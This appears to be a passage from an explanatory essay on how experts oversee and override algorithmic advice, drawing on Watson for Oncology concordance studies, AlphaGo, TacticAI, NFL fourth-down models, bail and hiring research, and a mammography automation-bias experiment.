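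The best reply is that these faults come from badly designed oversight, and that designers can fix some of them. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four things an overseer needs: enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and the right intentions. The operators at Three Mile Island had the power to keep the cooling on but lacked the information, so a better control panel would have helped them more than a reminder to be careful.

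A hospital can also measure whether its doctors have control over decisions. For each of a set of past scans, it could show half the doctors correct advice and the other half incorrect advice. If 95% of doctors accept the correct advice and 90% accept the incorrect advice, their approval depends very little on whether the advice is correct, and the model is in effect making the decision. If only 30% accept the incorrect advice, the doctors have real control. Airports run a similar check during live work. Their software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and notifies the screener afterwards that the weapon was not there.

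Training can also change how professionals respond to AI advice. Penda's clinical officers in Kenya acted on more of the software's warnings after managers coached them, although their problem had been ignoring good advice rather than accepting bad advice.

Green would accept much of this reply. Green proposes that an agency should have to show that its planned oversight works in practice before it adopts an algorithm, and that the public should have a chance to review the evidence. This seems a better rule than requiring a human decision, because it puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the model. It also suggests a fairer way to assign blame. If a hospital's own tests show that its doctors miss most of the model's mistakes of a certain type, it shouldn't discipline a doctor for missing one.

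### Objecting to the advice or to the machine

A manager who ignores a recommendation to change pitchers may think the advice is wrong, or may think a machine shouldn't have a part in the decision, however good its advice is. The records show an override either way, but evidence about accuracy is relevant only to the first objection.

People often make both arguments at once. Engadget's *MLB bans using dugout iPads for AI-powered in-game strategy calls* (2026) argues that the mathematically best choice may not be the best one given players' physical and emotional state. That is a claim about accuracy, and a good enough model could prove it wrong. The article also argues that replacing human intuition would take the joy out of the sport, an objection that would hold however often the software won. Coaches who refuse fourth-down charts could have either objection in mind, and so could fans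 who disliked it when the Oakland Ballers, a minor-league baseball club, let software manage a game.

Some objections to technology are about its effect on performance, even if they sound like a dislike of technology itself. Sports Illustrated reports that the Texas Rangers removed the tablets from their dugout because hitters were studying their swings when their manager wanted them to watch the game. A club could test whether the tablets hurt performance by comparing how its hitters do with and without them.

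A manager who rejects a program's advice but would take the same advice from a human analyst is objecting to the machine, while one who would change their mind after a season of good results is objecting to the advice. MLB's ban is an objection to the machine's part in the game, so the league didn't need to find out whether the programs picked good pitches. Good programs would even have strengthened its case, since a rich club could then have bought better decisions.

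Someone who refuses a model's help on principle will score badly on the usual measures, because every correct recommendation they turn down counts as under-reliance. The score reflects the benefit lost by following the principle, not poor judgement. In baseball, the teams that bear this loss also have a say in the rules, but in a hospital the patients bear it, so doctors shouldn't be the only ones to decide whether the principle is worth it.

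## Does expert approval predict that a recommendation will work?

Expert approval is a good test of recommendations if the advice experts approve works better than the advice they reject. It can mislead if they approve whatever resembles their own habits or reject better advice because it looks strange. The best evidence on whether experts favor familiar advice comes from a program for cancer doctors, and the usual example of good advice that looked wrong is a famous move in the board game Go.

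### How doctors taught Watson for Oncology

IBM began selling Watson for Oncology in the mid-2010s. Hospital staff entered a patient's details, and the system sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". It also found published studies to support its advice, so some users thought the advice came from research around the world.

A 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that Watson's cancer treatment advice came from doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. Reporters watched three of the hospital's specialists teach the system about bladder cancer. The specialists had to categorize each treatment for patients whose cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy, though they had little evidence about what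 to do for these patients. Later sessions used real patients' records, but the system still learned which treatments the doctors preferred rather than which patients lived longer.

Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and said that vast experience was the next best thing to randomised trials. That is a fair reason to share the hospital's advice with less experienced doctors. But a system that learns only from a hospital's preferences cannot detect where those preferences are wrong.

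### Why concordance is circular

Most of the published research on Watson measured concordance, the share of cases in which a model recommends what the experts chose. If the same experts trained the model, a high score shows only that it learned to reproduce their choices.

Suppose doctors choose the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients. A program that copies them perfectly is right for the same 80, and its concordance (how often it agrees with the doctors) is 100%. A better program that is right for 90 patients would disagree with the doctors about at least 10 patients and possibly as many as 30. Its concordance would be between 70% and 90%, so it would score lower than the copy.

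Comparing the program with doctors at another hospital is less circular, but if those doctors follow similar guidelines, their agreement adds little evidence that the recommendations work. Some hospitals abroad made the comparison more circular by adding their own treatments to the system. The manager of the Watson program at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok told STAT that doctors there saw little point in entering their treatments into Watson and then getting them back as recommendations.

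An AI system that reliably gives the advice a good specialist would give could still help a hospital that has no specialist. At UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Their patients may well have benefited, but the doctors' acceptance was not evidence that the advice was good, because they lacked the training to recognise bad advice.

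### What the concordance rates measured

A study at Manipal Hospitals in India reported that Watson agreed with a panel of specialists on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. According to Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, Watson had matched only 73% of the panel's original decisions. The researchers then asked the panel to reconsider only the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, so the agreement rate could rise but not fall.

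The rate also depended on what counted as a match. Most studies counted any treatment that Watson listed as recommended or for consideration, and a longer list is more likely to include the doctors' choice. The table shows how much this mattered in India and in three other analyses: *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019), *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) and *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021). The meta-analysis pooled nine studies, eight of which provided the higher figure.

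| Cases | "Recommended" only | "Recommended" or "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, India (before reconsideration) | 46% | 73% |
| Bowel cancer, South Korea | 46% | 87% |
| Stomach cancer, China | 43% | 55% |
| Pooled studies | 53% | 82% |

In the Korean study, the doctors' choices followed American guidelines in 97% of cases and Watson's recommendations in 88%, yet the two often differed. Guidelines frequently allow several treatments, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either choice was wrong.

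Agreement rates also differed between countries. On the broader definition, doctors and Watson agreed on 91% of bowel cancer cases at a Shanghai hospital, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*. For breast cancer, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists rates of 93% in India, 79% in China and 76% in Thailand. A Danish hospital found a rate of only about 33% and decided not to buy the system. Its doctors thought Watson relied too heavily on American studies. IBM updated the program between studies, which may explain some of the variation, but much of it reflects how closely local practice resembled New York's.

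In the Chinese stomach cancer study, doctors had given 55 of the 235 patients a drug combination that is common in China but that Watson did not offer. If Watson had offered it, every patient would have received the same treatment, but Tian and colleagues calculate that concordance would have risen from 54.5% to 77.9%.

IBM treated agreement and disagreement differently. In IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, its deputy chief health officer took the rise in the Indian figures, then reported as 73% to 90%, as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science. Agreement was only 45% for breast cancer that had spread to other parts of the body, but the officer said "Watson wasn't wrong" there, because doctors had overridden good advice to suit individual patients. That may be true, but if only agreement counts as evidence of a program's quality, no result could show that the program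 is bad.

A later study in Bangkok was better designed, though IBM paid for it. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) compared 313 pairs of treatments, each with one chosen by the hospital's doctors and one by Watson. The two treatments were identical in 166 pairs. For the other 147, a panel of the hospital's cancer specialists judged both options blind. They found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 pairs and their colleagues' in 47.

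Those 47 rejections are a problem for every concordance study, because such studies treat what doctors did as the correct answer. But the Bangkok panel favoured the hospital's doctors by defining "acceptable" as consistent with the hospital's practice. It also never reviewed the identical pairs, some of which may have been equally out of date.

### Unsafe advice and missing outcomes

Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) summarises slides from internal IBM presentations in 2017, which STAT obtained in 2018. In one case, Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carried a warning against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. According to another document, one or two doctors had trained the system on invented cases that engineers had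 compiled.

Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the unsafe recommendations were from tests of the system, not advice about actual patients. It defended the invented cases by saying that old records don't always reflect the newest treatments. Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed and that IBM disputed STAT's account.

Any cancer specialist should spot a mistake like the one about bleeding, so expert review is a good safeguard against it. A concordance rate is a poor safeguard because recommending a dangerous drug and differing harmlessly in preference each count as one disagreement.

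When STAT investigated in 2017, IBM had not run a clinical trial to test whether Watson helped patients. Andrew Norden, who had recently left his post as an IBM deputy health chief, said that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. Watson's benefit was less obvious than a parachute's, because cancer patients without Watson still had doctors, who often chose the same treatment.

Tian and colleagues came closest to measuring outcomes. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. The researchers think this supports the program, but they did not assign treatments at random. About 21% of the matching group had early-stage cancer, compared with 8% of the others. A large difference remained after the researchers adjusted for stage, but hidden differences between patients could explain some of it, as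 with the AI Clinician. The drugs themselves probably don't explain the whole gap, because about half of the non-matching group got the Chinese combination, which the researchers describe as similarly safe and effective.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. At move 37 of the second game, it played a stone in a largely open area on the right of the board. One English-language commentator called the move very surprising, and the other thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, later wrote for Google Arts & Culture that the move went against all conventional teaching. AlphaGo had calculated a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a human would play it.

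The program could find such a move because it had learned from its own wins and losses as well as from experts. Google DeepMind explains that the program first trained on thousands of expert games, much as Watson trained on doctors' choices, and then played thousands of games against versions of itself. A program that only imitated experts would almost never have played move 37, and a concordance study would have counted the move as an error.

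AlphaGo won the game. According to the Future of Life Institute, Lee said afterwards that he had not felt ahead at any point. He later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine, but that the move had changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

The story is weaker evidence against expert opinion than it seems. A win doesn't prove that any one move was good, and AlphaGo might have won with an ordinary move too. It also lost the fourth game after following a brilliant move by Lee with an error at move 79, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). Move 37 shows that experts can misjudge a good move at first sight. To find out how often they do, researchers would need to collect all the moves experts disliked, including forgotten ones, and count how many worked.

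An odd suggestion from a football model such as TacticAI also deserves less trust than one from AlphaGo, because AlphaGo tested unusual moves in thousands of games against itself, while TacticAI learned only from recorded corners.

### What happened after the TacticAI study

The Liverpool raters strongly preferred TacticAI's setups, but no player had tried one when the study appeared in a journal in March 2024, according to eNCA's *Google's new AI for corner kick tactics gets Liverpool approval*. Andy Harland, a professor of sports technology at Loughborough University who was not involved, said only use in future matches would show whether the tool had any value. He added that the systems might cancel each other out if every club used its own AI.

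An article in The Conversation discussed an attacking corner that Liverpool took against Manchester United in the last minute of extra time, with the score at 3–3. United won the ball, broke forward and scored the winning goal. Even if Liverpool's corner was the one most likely to produce a goal, keeping the ball and waiting for penalties might have been wiser. Raters who judge a setup without knowing the state of the match can't take that into account.

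Liverpool said from the start that it was exploring TacticAI and had not committed to using it on match days. The Irish Times reports that the team was no better than mid-table at set pieces (corners, free kicks and other restarts) in 2024–25, when it won the league. Halfway through the next season it had conceded 12 goals from set pieces and scored three, and it dismissed its set-piece coach, Aaron Briggs. The newspaper's writer thinks the coaches almost certainly had access to TacticAI's advice, but that is a guess. No public evidence shows that the tool helped or hurt the team's results.

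Even if we knew that Liverpool had used it, we could conclude little about whether the advice works. Twelve goals in half a season is consistent with a long-run average of about six to 21 per half-season, and the players might have carried out good advice badly.

In June 2026 Google announced that the Brazilian club Palmeiras would be the first to use TacticAI for open play. The system now forecasts movement up to eight seconds ahead, and the club's data scientists can drag players to new positions on a screen to see how both teams might respond. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind’s TacticAI can predict football plays 8 seconds before they happen* gives no match results. It says the Liverpool experts validated the system, but they judged still pictures of corners, so their approval is very little evidence of how well it will work in open play.

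### When approval is worth having

Experts are most useful for ruling out advice that can't work. A coach knows which defenders are too slow for a run, and a Korean doctor knows which drugs the national insurance system won't pay for. Zhou and colleagues describe a Chinese patient with lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended the standard treatment, which could have spread the tuberculosis and quickly killed the patient, so the doctors treated the tuberculosis first.

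An expert's objection is strong evidence when other people can check the reason for it, for example by reading the study cited for a recommendation. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a type of chemotherapy for patients whose breast cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but cited a study of patients whose cancer had.

Experts' opinions are also more reliable in familiar cases, where they have seen the results of similar decisions, than when the advice is new or its benefit is small. If a setup reduced the share of corners that lead to a shot from 24% to 20%, a Premier League team would face about eight fewer shots a season, and luck often changes the total by that much between seasons. Coaches have therefore had little chance to learn which setups are slightly better, however many corners they have watched.

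### The missing study

No published study of TacticAI or TacEleven shows whether the setups experts approve do better on the field than the ones they reject. Researchers could test this by generating many corner defences with a model and removing any that players couldn't carry out. Coaches from outside the participating clubs would rate the rest blind. Each club would then use approved and rejected setups in randomly chosen matches, without knowing the ratings, and the researchers would compare the shots conceded with each type.

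If teams conceded shots at 20% of corners with approved setups and 24% with rejected ones, approval would be a useful guide. If the rate was 20% with both, clubs that relied on approval would be rejecting setups that work just as well as the approved ones. Like the league-wide trial of a single new setup, this study would need most of a season's corners to detect a difference of four percentage points. Adding a third group of matches with the clubs' usual setups would show whether either kind was an improvement, but would increase the number of corners needed by half.

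Clubs would be reluctant to risk points on a setup that their coaches disliked. Players might also defend half-heartedly in it, and then the setup could fail because the coaches disapproved of it. Using only setups that the raters disagreed about would reduce both problems, but it would leave out the advice that experts dislike most.

A simpler first step would be to show coaches past corners, paused at the moment of the kick, and ask which led to a shot. Comparing corners defended by the same team would partly control for the quality of the defenders. The test would not include new setups, but coaches who can't tell which ordinary defences are about to fail are unlikely to judge unfamiliar ones better.

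Doctors can't ethically give patients a treatment they believe is harmful, but they can randomise patients between treatments they consider acceptable. In 53 pairs, Watson and the hospital had chosen different treatments and the Bangkok panel found both acceptable. The panel preferred Watson's in 18 and the hospital's in 14, and had no preference in the rest. A much larger trial that randomised such patients between the two treatments could show whether they live longer on the one the panel prefers.

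## When experts overrule a model, are they usually right?

When Watson and doctors in Bangkok chose different cancer treatments, a panel that did not know who had chosen each treatment rejected Watson's choice more often than the doctors'. But in studies that compared hiring managers' and bail judges' overrides with later outcomes, most of those who overruled a model made worse decisions than the model, though a minority made better ones.

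### The broken leg

The best argument for overruling a model is still Paul Meehl's example in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. The broken leg is a good reason to overrule the formula because it almost settles the question by itself and other people can check it. It would also be hard to build into the formula, since hardly anyone in the data will have broken a leg the day before. A feeling that the man looked tired on Thursday is a weaker reason because none of this is true of it.

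Meehl thought professionals overused the argument. In a 1989 paper with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, which CogSci Summaries quotes, he wrote that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

Overriding a model for a few imagined exceptions can cancel out the benefit of spotting the real ones. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and two of its ten mistakes involve a broken leg. An expert who overrides only those two raises the total to 92. Another expert overrides the same two and eight more that merely look unusual. The model will probably be right in about seven of those eight, because it is right in most ordinary cases. This expert corrects three mistakes and makes seven new ones, which leaves 86 right decisions, four fewer than the model alone.

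### A catcher with a headache

On September 6, 2025, the Oakland Ballers let a program choose the lineup, pitching changes and substitutes for a home game against the Great Falls Voyagers. Manager Aaron Miles followed its instructions on a tablet. Before the game, he expected he might have to step in if a player was injured or needed rest, according to This Is Tucson.

Miles's one override concerned the starting catcher. Ynetnews' *From moneyball to machineball* reports that the catcher had woken up that morning with a headache, which the program had no information about. A headache is less decisive than a broken leg, since a catcher can play with one, but Miles could ask him how he felt. Somebody could also have entered the headache into the program. In some broken-leg cases like this, better communication would remove the need for an override. Earlier in the season, an AI tool Miles was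 trying out had made a simpler mistake when it gave him the previous year's roster.

The decisions that Miles left alone are harder to judge. With two out in the eighth inning and Oakland leading 1–0, the program replaced the pitcher, James Colyer, with Connor Sullivan. Sullivan got the last out of the inning, but in the ninth he gave up a two-run home run that tied the game at 2–2, as the Pioneer League's *September 6, 2025 Great Falls Voyagers at Oakland Ballers* (2025) records. Nobody can know whether Colyer would have done better. Fans booed the change, but Miles said he would have made the same moves. Oakland won the game in the knockout round, a home-run contest that the league uses instead of extra innings.

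KQED's *Ballers Bring Home Oakland's First Baseball Title Since 1989* describes the game as "managed entirely by AI". That is nearly true, but a person still decided when to send runners home, and Miles dealt with the catcher.

### How often football coaches follow the numbers

Fourth-down decisions in American football provide more evidence than a single baseball game. Coaches have made tens of thousands of them, and anyone can compare these decisions with a win-probability model's advice.

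In the first nine weeks of the 2021 season, the National Football League's published model rated going for it above kicking on 268 fourth downs, by at least two percentage points of win probability. Coaches went for it on 147 of them, or 55%, the highest rate since the league's records of this kind began in 2016, according to the *Next Gen Stats Decision Guide* (2021). If the model was right, the other 121 decisions reduced teams' expected wins by at least 2.4 in total.

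Some of the 121 cases may not have been overrides. A coach might never have seen the league's advice, or might have followed his own club's charts, which could have recommended a kick.

A coach also needs a stronger reason to override a model when its recommended option leads by a wide margin. In one game that season, the Baltimore Ravens led the Kansas City Chiefs by a point with about a minute left and needed a little over a yard to keep the ball. The model put their chance of gaining it at 76%, and their chance of winning at 22.6 percentage points higher if they went for it than if they punted. The published figures imply that punting would have been right only if the chance of gaining the yard was below about 40%. An injury to their quarterback, Lamar Jackson, might have lowered it that far, but a feeling that the defence was playing well should not have. They went for it and Jackson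 gained the yard. On the Patriots' play that Brill and colleagues analysed, the model's margin was only about one percentage point, so a limping blocker could have justified overriding it.

Over longer periods, the clubs look more alike. *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* compares decisions from 2021 to 2025 with a model from PFF, a football statistics company. The Buffalo Bills agreed with the model most often, at 81.2%, and the Dallas Cowboys least often, at 71.6%. These rates are higher than the 55% from 2021, probably because they include many fourth downs on which any coach would kick.

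Teams that agree with the model about equally often can differ widely in how bold they are. The Seattle Seahawks went for it only 90 times in those five seasons, fewer than any other team, and had the second-highest rate of agreement (79.8%). The Cleveland Browns went for it 187 times and came third (79.4%). The league as a whole has become much bolder, averaging 30.75 attempts per team in 2025, up from 16.72 ten years earlier. For the 2026 season, Smith (2026), in *Lions vs. Patriots matches up this year's two most aggressive head coaches*, ranks the coaches of Detroit and New England as the most aggressive, but that ranking doesn't show whether they choose the right moments.

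College teams in the top division also go for it more often than they used to, on 25.4% of fourth downs in 2024, up from 20.0% in 2016. Championship Analytics sells college teams a binder of colour-coded charts, which coaches call "the book", in which a green box means go for it and a red one means kick. CBS Sports' *No punt intended* reports that the firm was advising 104 of the division's 136 programmes by the start of the 2025 season.

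The share of attempts that succeeded also rose, from 50.7% to 53.1%. If coaches in 2016 had already been taking all the good chances, the extra attempts should have lowered the success rate, although better offences may have hidden some of the effect. The charts may not be the only reason coaches changed their behaviour. Michael McRoberts, who founded the firm, thinks coaches became willing to gamble partly because they saw their peers do it.

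### Why coaches refuse

Some coaches say the charts leave out things that matter. Alabama's Kalen DeBoer rarely departs from them but makes allowances for wind, weather and which players are available. Any of these could be a good reason to overrule the charts if the charts don't already account for it. Missouri's Eli Drinkwitz gives a different reason: "They pay me to make the decisions, not defer to a book." His objection is about who should decide, so better charts wouldn't change it.

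Other coaches seem to judge the advice by how it last turned out. Late in the first half at Clemson, LSU's Brian Kelly followed the charts and went for it near the goal line, and a receiver fumbled. Kelly said afterwards that he should have kicked a field goal. He may be right, because only 15 seconds were left, but the fumble is poor evidence for it. Auburn's Hugh Freeze followed his instinct against Baylor when the charts recommended a field goal. His team scored a touchdown, but that is equally poor evidence that he was right.

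Arkansas coach Sam Pittman relied on the charts in 2022, when his team converted only 45% of its fourth downs, and then stopped using them. Arkansas has converted more than 60% every year since. But a coach can raise that rate by attempting only easy fourth downs, so the higher rate doesn't mean that Pittman now makes better decisions.

McRoberts finds coaches hardest to persuade three or four yards from the goal line, where trying for a touchdown may be more likely to fail than succeed. A touchdown is worth about seven points with the extra point, and a field goal is worth three. Trying for the touchdown brings more points on average if the chance of scoring is above 3 ÷ 7, or about 43%, even if the kick is certain to succeed. A failed attempt also leaves the opponents near their own goal line, which lowers the break-even chance. Coaches who want at least a 50% chance therefore reject some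 attempts that would be better than kicking.

Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, tried to measure this caution. They assumed that each NFL coach chose correctly given his goals, then inferred those goals from his decisions. A coach who wants the best average result ranks his options by their averages, while a cautious coach might rank them by how they turn out on a fairly bad day, which the researchers expressed as a percentile.

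Suppose going for it leaves a team four points better off 55% of the time and two points worse off 45% of the time, while kicking always leaves it one point better off. Going for it has the higher average, 1.3 points. If 100 such attempts are ranked from worst to best, the 40th is a two-point loss and the 50th is a four-point gain, so a coach who judges by the 40th percentile will kick, while one who judges by the 50th will go for it.

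Between 2014 and 2022, coaches behaved as if they were judging options by the low percentiles of their possible outcomes, especially in their own half of the field. They became less cautious but remained more cautious than Ben Baldwin's model in almost every situation. The clearest exception was in the opponents' half when they had less than a 5% chance of winning, where they took about as much risk as the model recommended.

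That exception is hard to explain if coaches usually kick because they know something about their players that isn't in the model. They would presumably still know it when they were losing. The exception makes more sense if coaches are worried about blame, because a coach who is about to lose has little to fear from a failed gamble. Sandholtz said in BYU News' *Risk it or kick it?* that coaches think about their reputation and how owners and fans see them. Ruscio and Guiliano also describe a 2018 study by Owens and Roach, who found that college coaches with secure jobs were bolder than those at risk of losing theirs. Kicking may be sensible for a coach in trouble even if it is a poor choice for his club. Using a matched comparison, Yam and Lopez estimated that bad fourth-down decisions lose each team about 0.4 wins a year.

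But the method can't distinguish a frightened coach from one who kicks for a good reason that is missing from the records. Sandholtz and colleagues also point to research showing that the models tend to recommend going for it too often, so some of the kicks that look timid were probably right. Teams go for it when they expect to succeed, so their results make an attempt look easier than it would be for other teams. Public records also round distances, and coaches are more willing to go for it when they need only inches, so the success rate for "one yard" comes disproportionately from the easiest attempts.

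### Why agreement goes with winning

Ruscio and Guiliano found that teams won more when they followed the model's advice, which seems to count against overriding it. Across 607 team seasons, the correlation between wins and agreement with the model was 0.80, very high for a decision that comes up a few times a game. Teams that simply went for it more often tended to win less, with a correlation of −0.46.

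Team strength could produce much of the first correlation. The model recommended going for it on only 13.7% of fourth downs for teams that bookmakers expected to win by at least seven points, but on 67.4% for teams expected to lose by that much. If every coach had ignored the model and gone for it on a random 13% of fourth downs, the actual average, coaches of the heavy favourites would have agreed with the model 77% of the time and coaches of the heavy underdogs 37%. Favourites also win more, so agreement would be correlated with winning even if no coach made better decisions than the rest.

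The negative correlation probably has a similar cause, because teams that are behind late in a game have to go for it. Sandholtz and colleagues adjusted for team strength and still found that coaches who accepted more risk gained more points on fourth down, but risk tolerance explained only about 5% of the variation.

### Where researchers can score overrides

Hiring provides better evidence. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could make exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. After the companies introduced the test, new workers stayed in the job about 15% longer.

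Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with similar applicants to choose from and found that those who made more exceptions to the model's recommendations hired people who left sooner. If managers made exceptions because they had spotted something good about an applicant, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. Managers may care about more than how long people stay, but the researchers also looked at output where they had records of it and found no sign that the exceptions improved it.

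Bail decisions are harder to score because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied a court where cases reached judges more or less at random. Lenient judges released many defendants similar to those strict judges detained, and how the released defendants behaved helps show what the detained ones would have done if released.

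When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that it lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to striking events. A ban on overrides would have improved the average decision but lost what these judges contributed. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would need long records, because after a few dozen cases the judges at the top would mostly be the lucky ones.

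Algorithms don't always deserve this much deference. In *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) report a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw a risk score in only some cases. Across 1,891 cases, the score made little difference to the judge's decisions or the defendants' behaviour. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, estimated that following the score alone would have led to worse cash bail decisions than the judge's. Whether overriding helps depends on how good the algorithm is as well as on the expert, so a court can't assume that its algorithm would make better decisions than its judges because another court's did.

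Radiologists can have useful information that an AI model lacks and still not make better diagnoses with its help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a model's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the model did not have. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. Seeing the model's predictions did not improve them on average, even though the predictions were more accurate than most of the radiologists. High-confidence predictions helped, but uncertain ones made diagnoses worse.

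Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, which leads to bad overrides. They also treated the prediction as independent of their reading, although both were based on the same image.

The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, can have a large effect. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four, which raises the chance from 10% to 31%. If the AI had separate evidence of the same strength, the chance would rise to 64%. But if the AI has only detected the same shadow, the chance should stay at 31%, and a radiologist who counts it twice will be far too confident. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals would usually do better to give each case either to a radiologist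 or to the AI.

### Aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, tested whether people reject algorithms as such. Participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course, and could then base their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They gave up on the model more quickly than on a person who made the same kind of mistake.

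In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported what looks like the reverse. In one experiment, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and revised their guesses. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the advice when told it came from an algorithm and 30% when told it came from other people.

The two results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and most of them were comparing it with other people. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professionals who work with a model every day see its mistakes and can use their own judgement instead, so they are closer to the people Dietvorst and colleagues studied. Pittman's decision to set the charts aside after a bad season fits this pattern.

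Neither paper has much evidence about experts. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test professionals in their own field. Logg and colleagues included a group of US national security professionals who regularly made forecasts. The professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

Dietvorst and colleagues later reported a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A football team could let the coach adjust the model's estimate of the chance of gaining the yards, say by up to ten percentage points, and then recalculate the recommendation. The coach would contribute what he knows about his players, and the model would supply the win probabilities, which he can't estimate from experience. An adjustment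 of that size would not have changed the recommendation on the Ravens' play, and it shouldn't have unless Jackson was hurt.

### What an override log should record

An override is most likely to help when the expert can name a fact that the model lacks, that someone else can check, and that is important enough to reverse the recommendation. It is least likely to help when the expert is weighing the same facts differently or reacting to the last result. Whether a reason justifies an override also depends on what the model already includes. A strong wind could justify overriding a chart that leaves out the weather, but Ruscio and Guiliano's model already includes wind speed, so a coach who adjusts for it would be counting it twice.

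An organisation can find out which of its own overrides help if it keeps the right records. For every case, including those in which the expert followed the advice, the log should contain:

- the model's recommendation and the size of its margin
- what the expert would have done without it, where there is time to ask
- the reason for any override, written down before anyone knows the outcome, and whether the model already had that information
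- what happened

The reasons matter because a total can hide the useful overrides. This table shows an invented log from a hospital where later tests revealed the right answer to a yes-or-no question:

| Reason for the override | Overrides | Expert right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the model lacked | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| A different reading of the same facts | 100 | 38 | 62 |
| No reason recorded | 60 | 21 | 39 |
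| **All overrides** | **200** | **89** | **111** |

Overall, the overrides led to 22 more mistakes than following the model would have. But overrides based on a new fact prevented 20 mistakes, and the hospital would lose that benefit if it discouraged all overrides. It should ask doctors to give a specific fact when they override the model, and it should add facts that come up often to the model.

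We can't fill in the last two columns for football, because nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to. A club could flip a coin whenever the coach and the model disagree, but it would need about 20,000 disagreements to detect a difference of two percentage points in games won, and the whole league has fewer than 4,000 fourth downs a season. Scoring the coach's estimates of the chance of gaining the yards would be more practical. Teams nearly always try to gain the yards on third down, so the result is visible whatever the coach thinks of the chances. Ruscio and Guiliano's data include about 240 third downs per team each season. If the coach recorded his estimate before each one, the club could see after a few seasons whether his adjustments were more accurate than the model's figures, and whether they were better when he cited an injury than when he relied on a feeling.

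## Do experts notice wrong advice, and what helps them notice?

A model's mistakes are more dangerous when nobody objects to them than when an expert suspects an error and overrides the model. To study unchallenged mistakes, researchers choose advice they know is wrong, give it to professionals and count how often the professionals follow it.

### Planting wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had in fact chosen its suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale on which the higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. The table shows how often they chose the correct category:

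| Radiologists | Number | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that tested the system only on cases it got right would have seen little difference between beginners and veterans.

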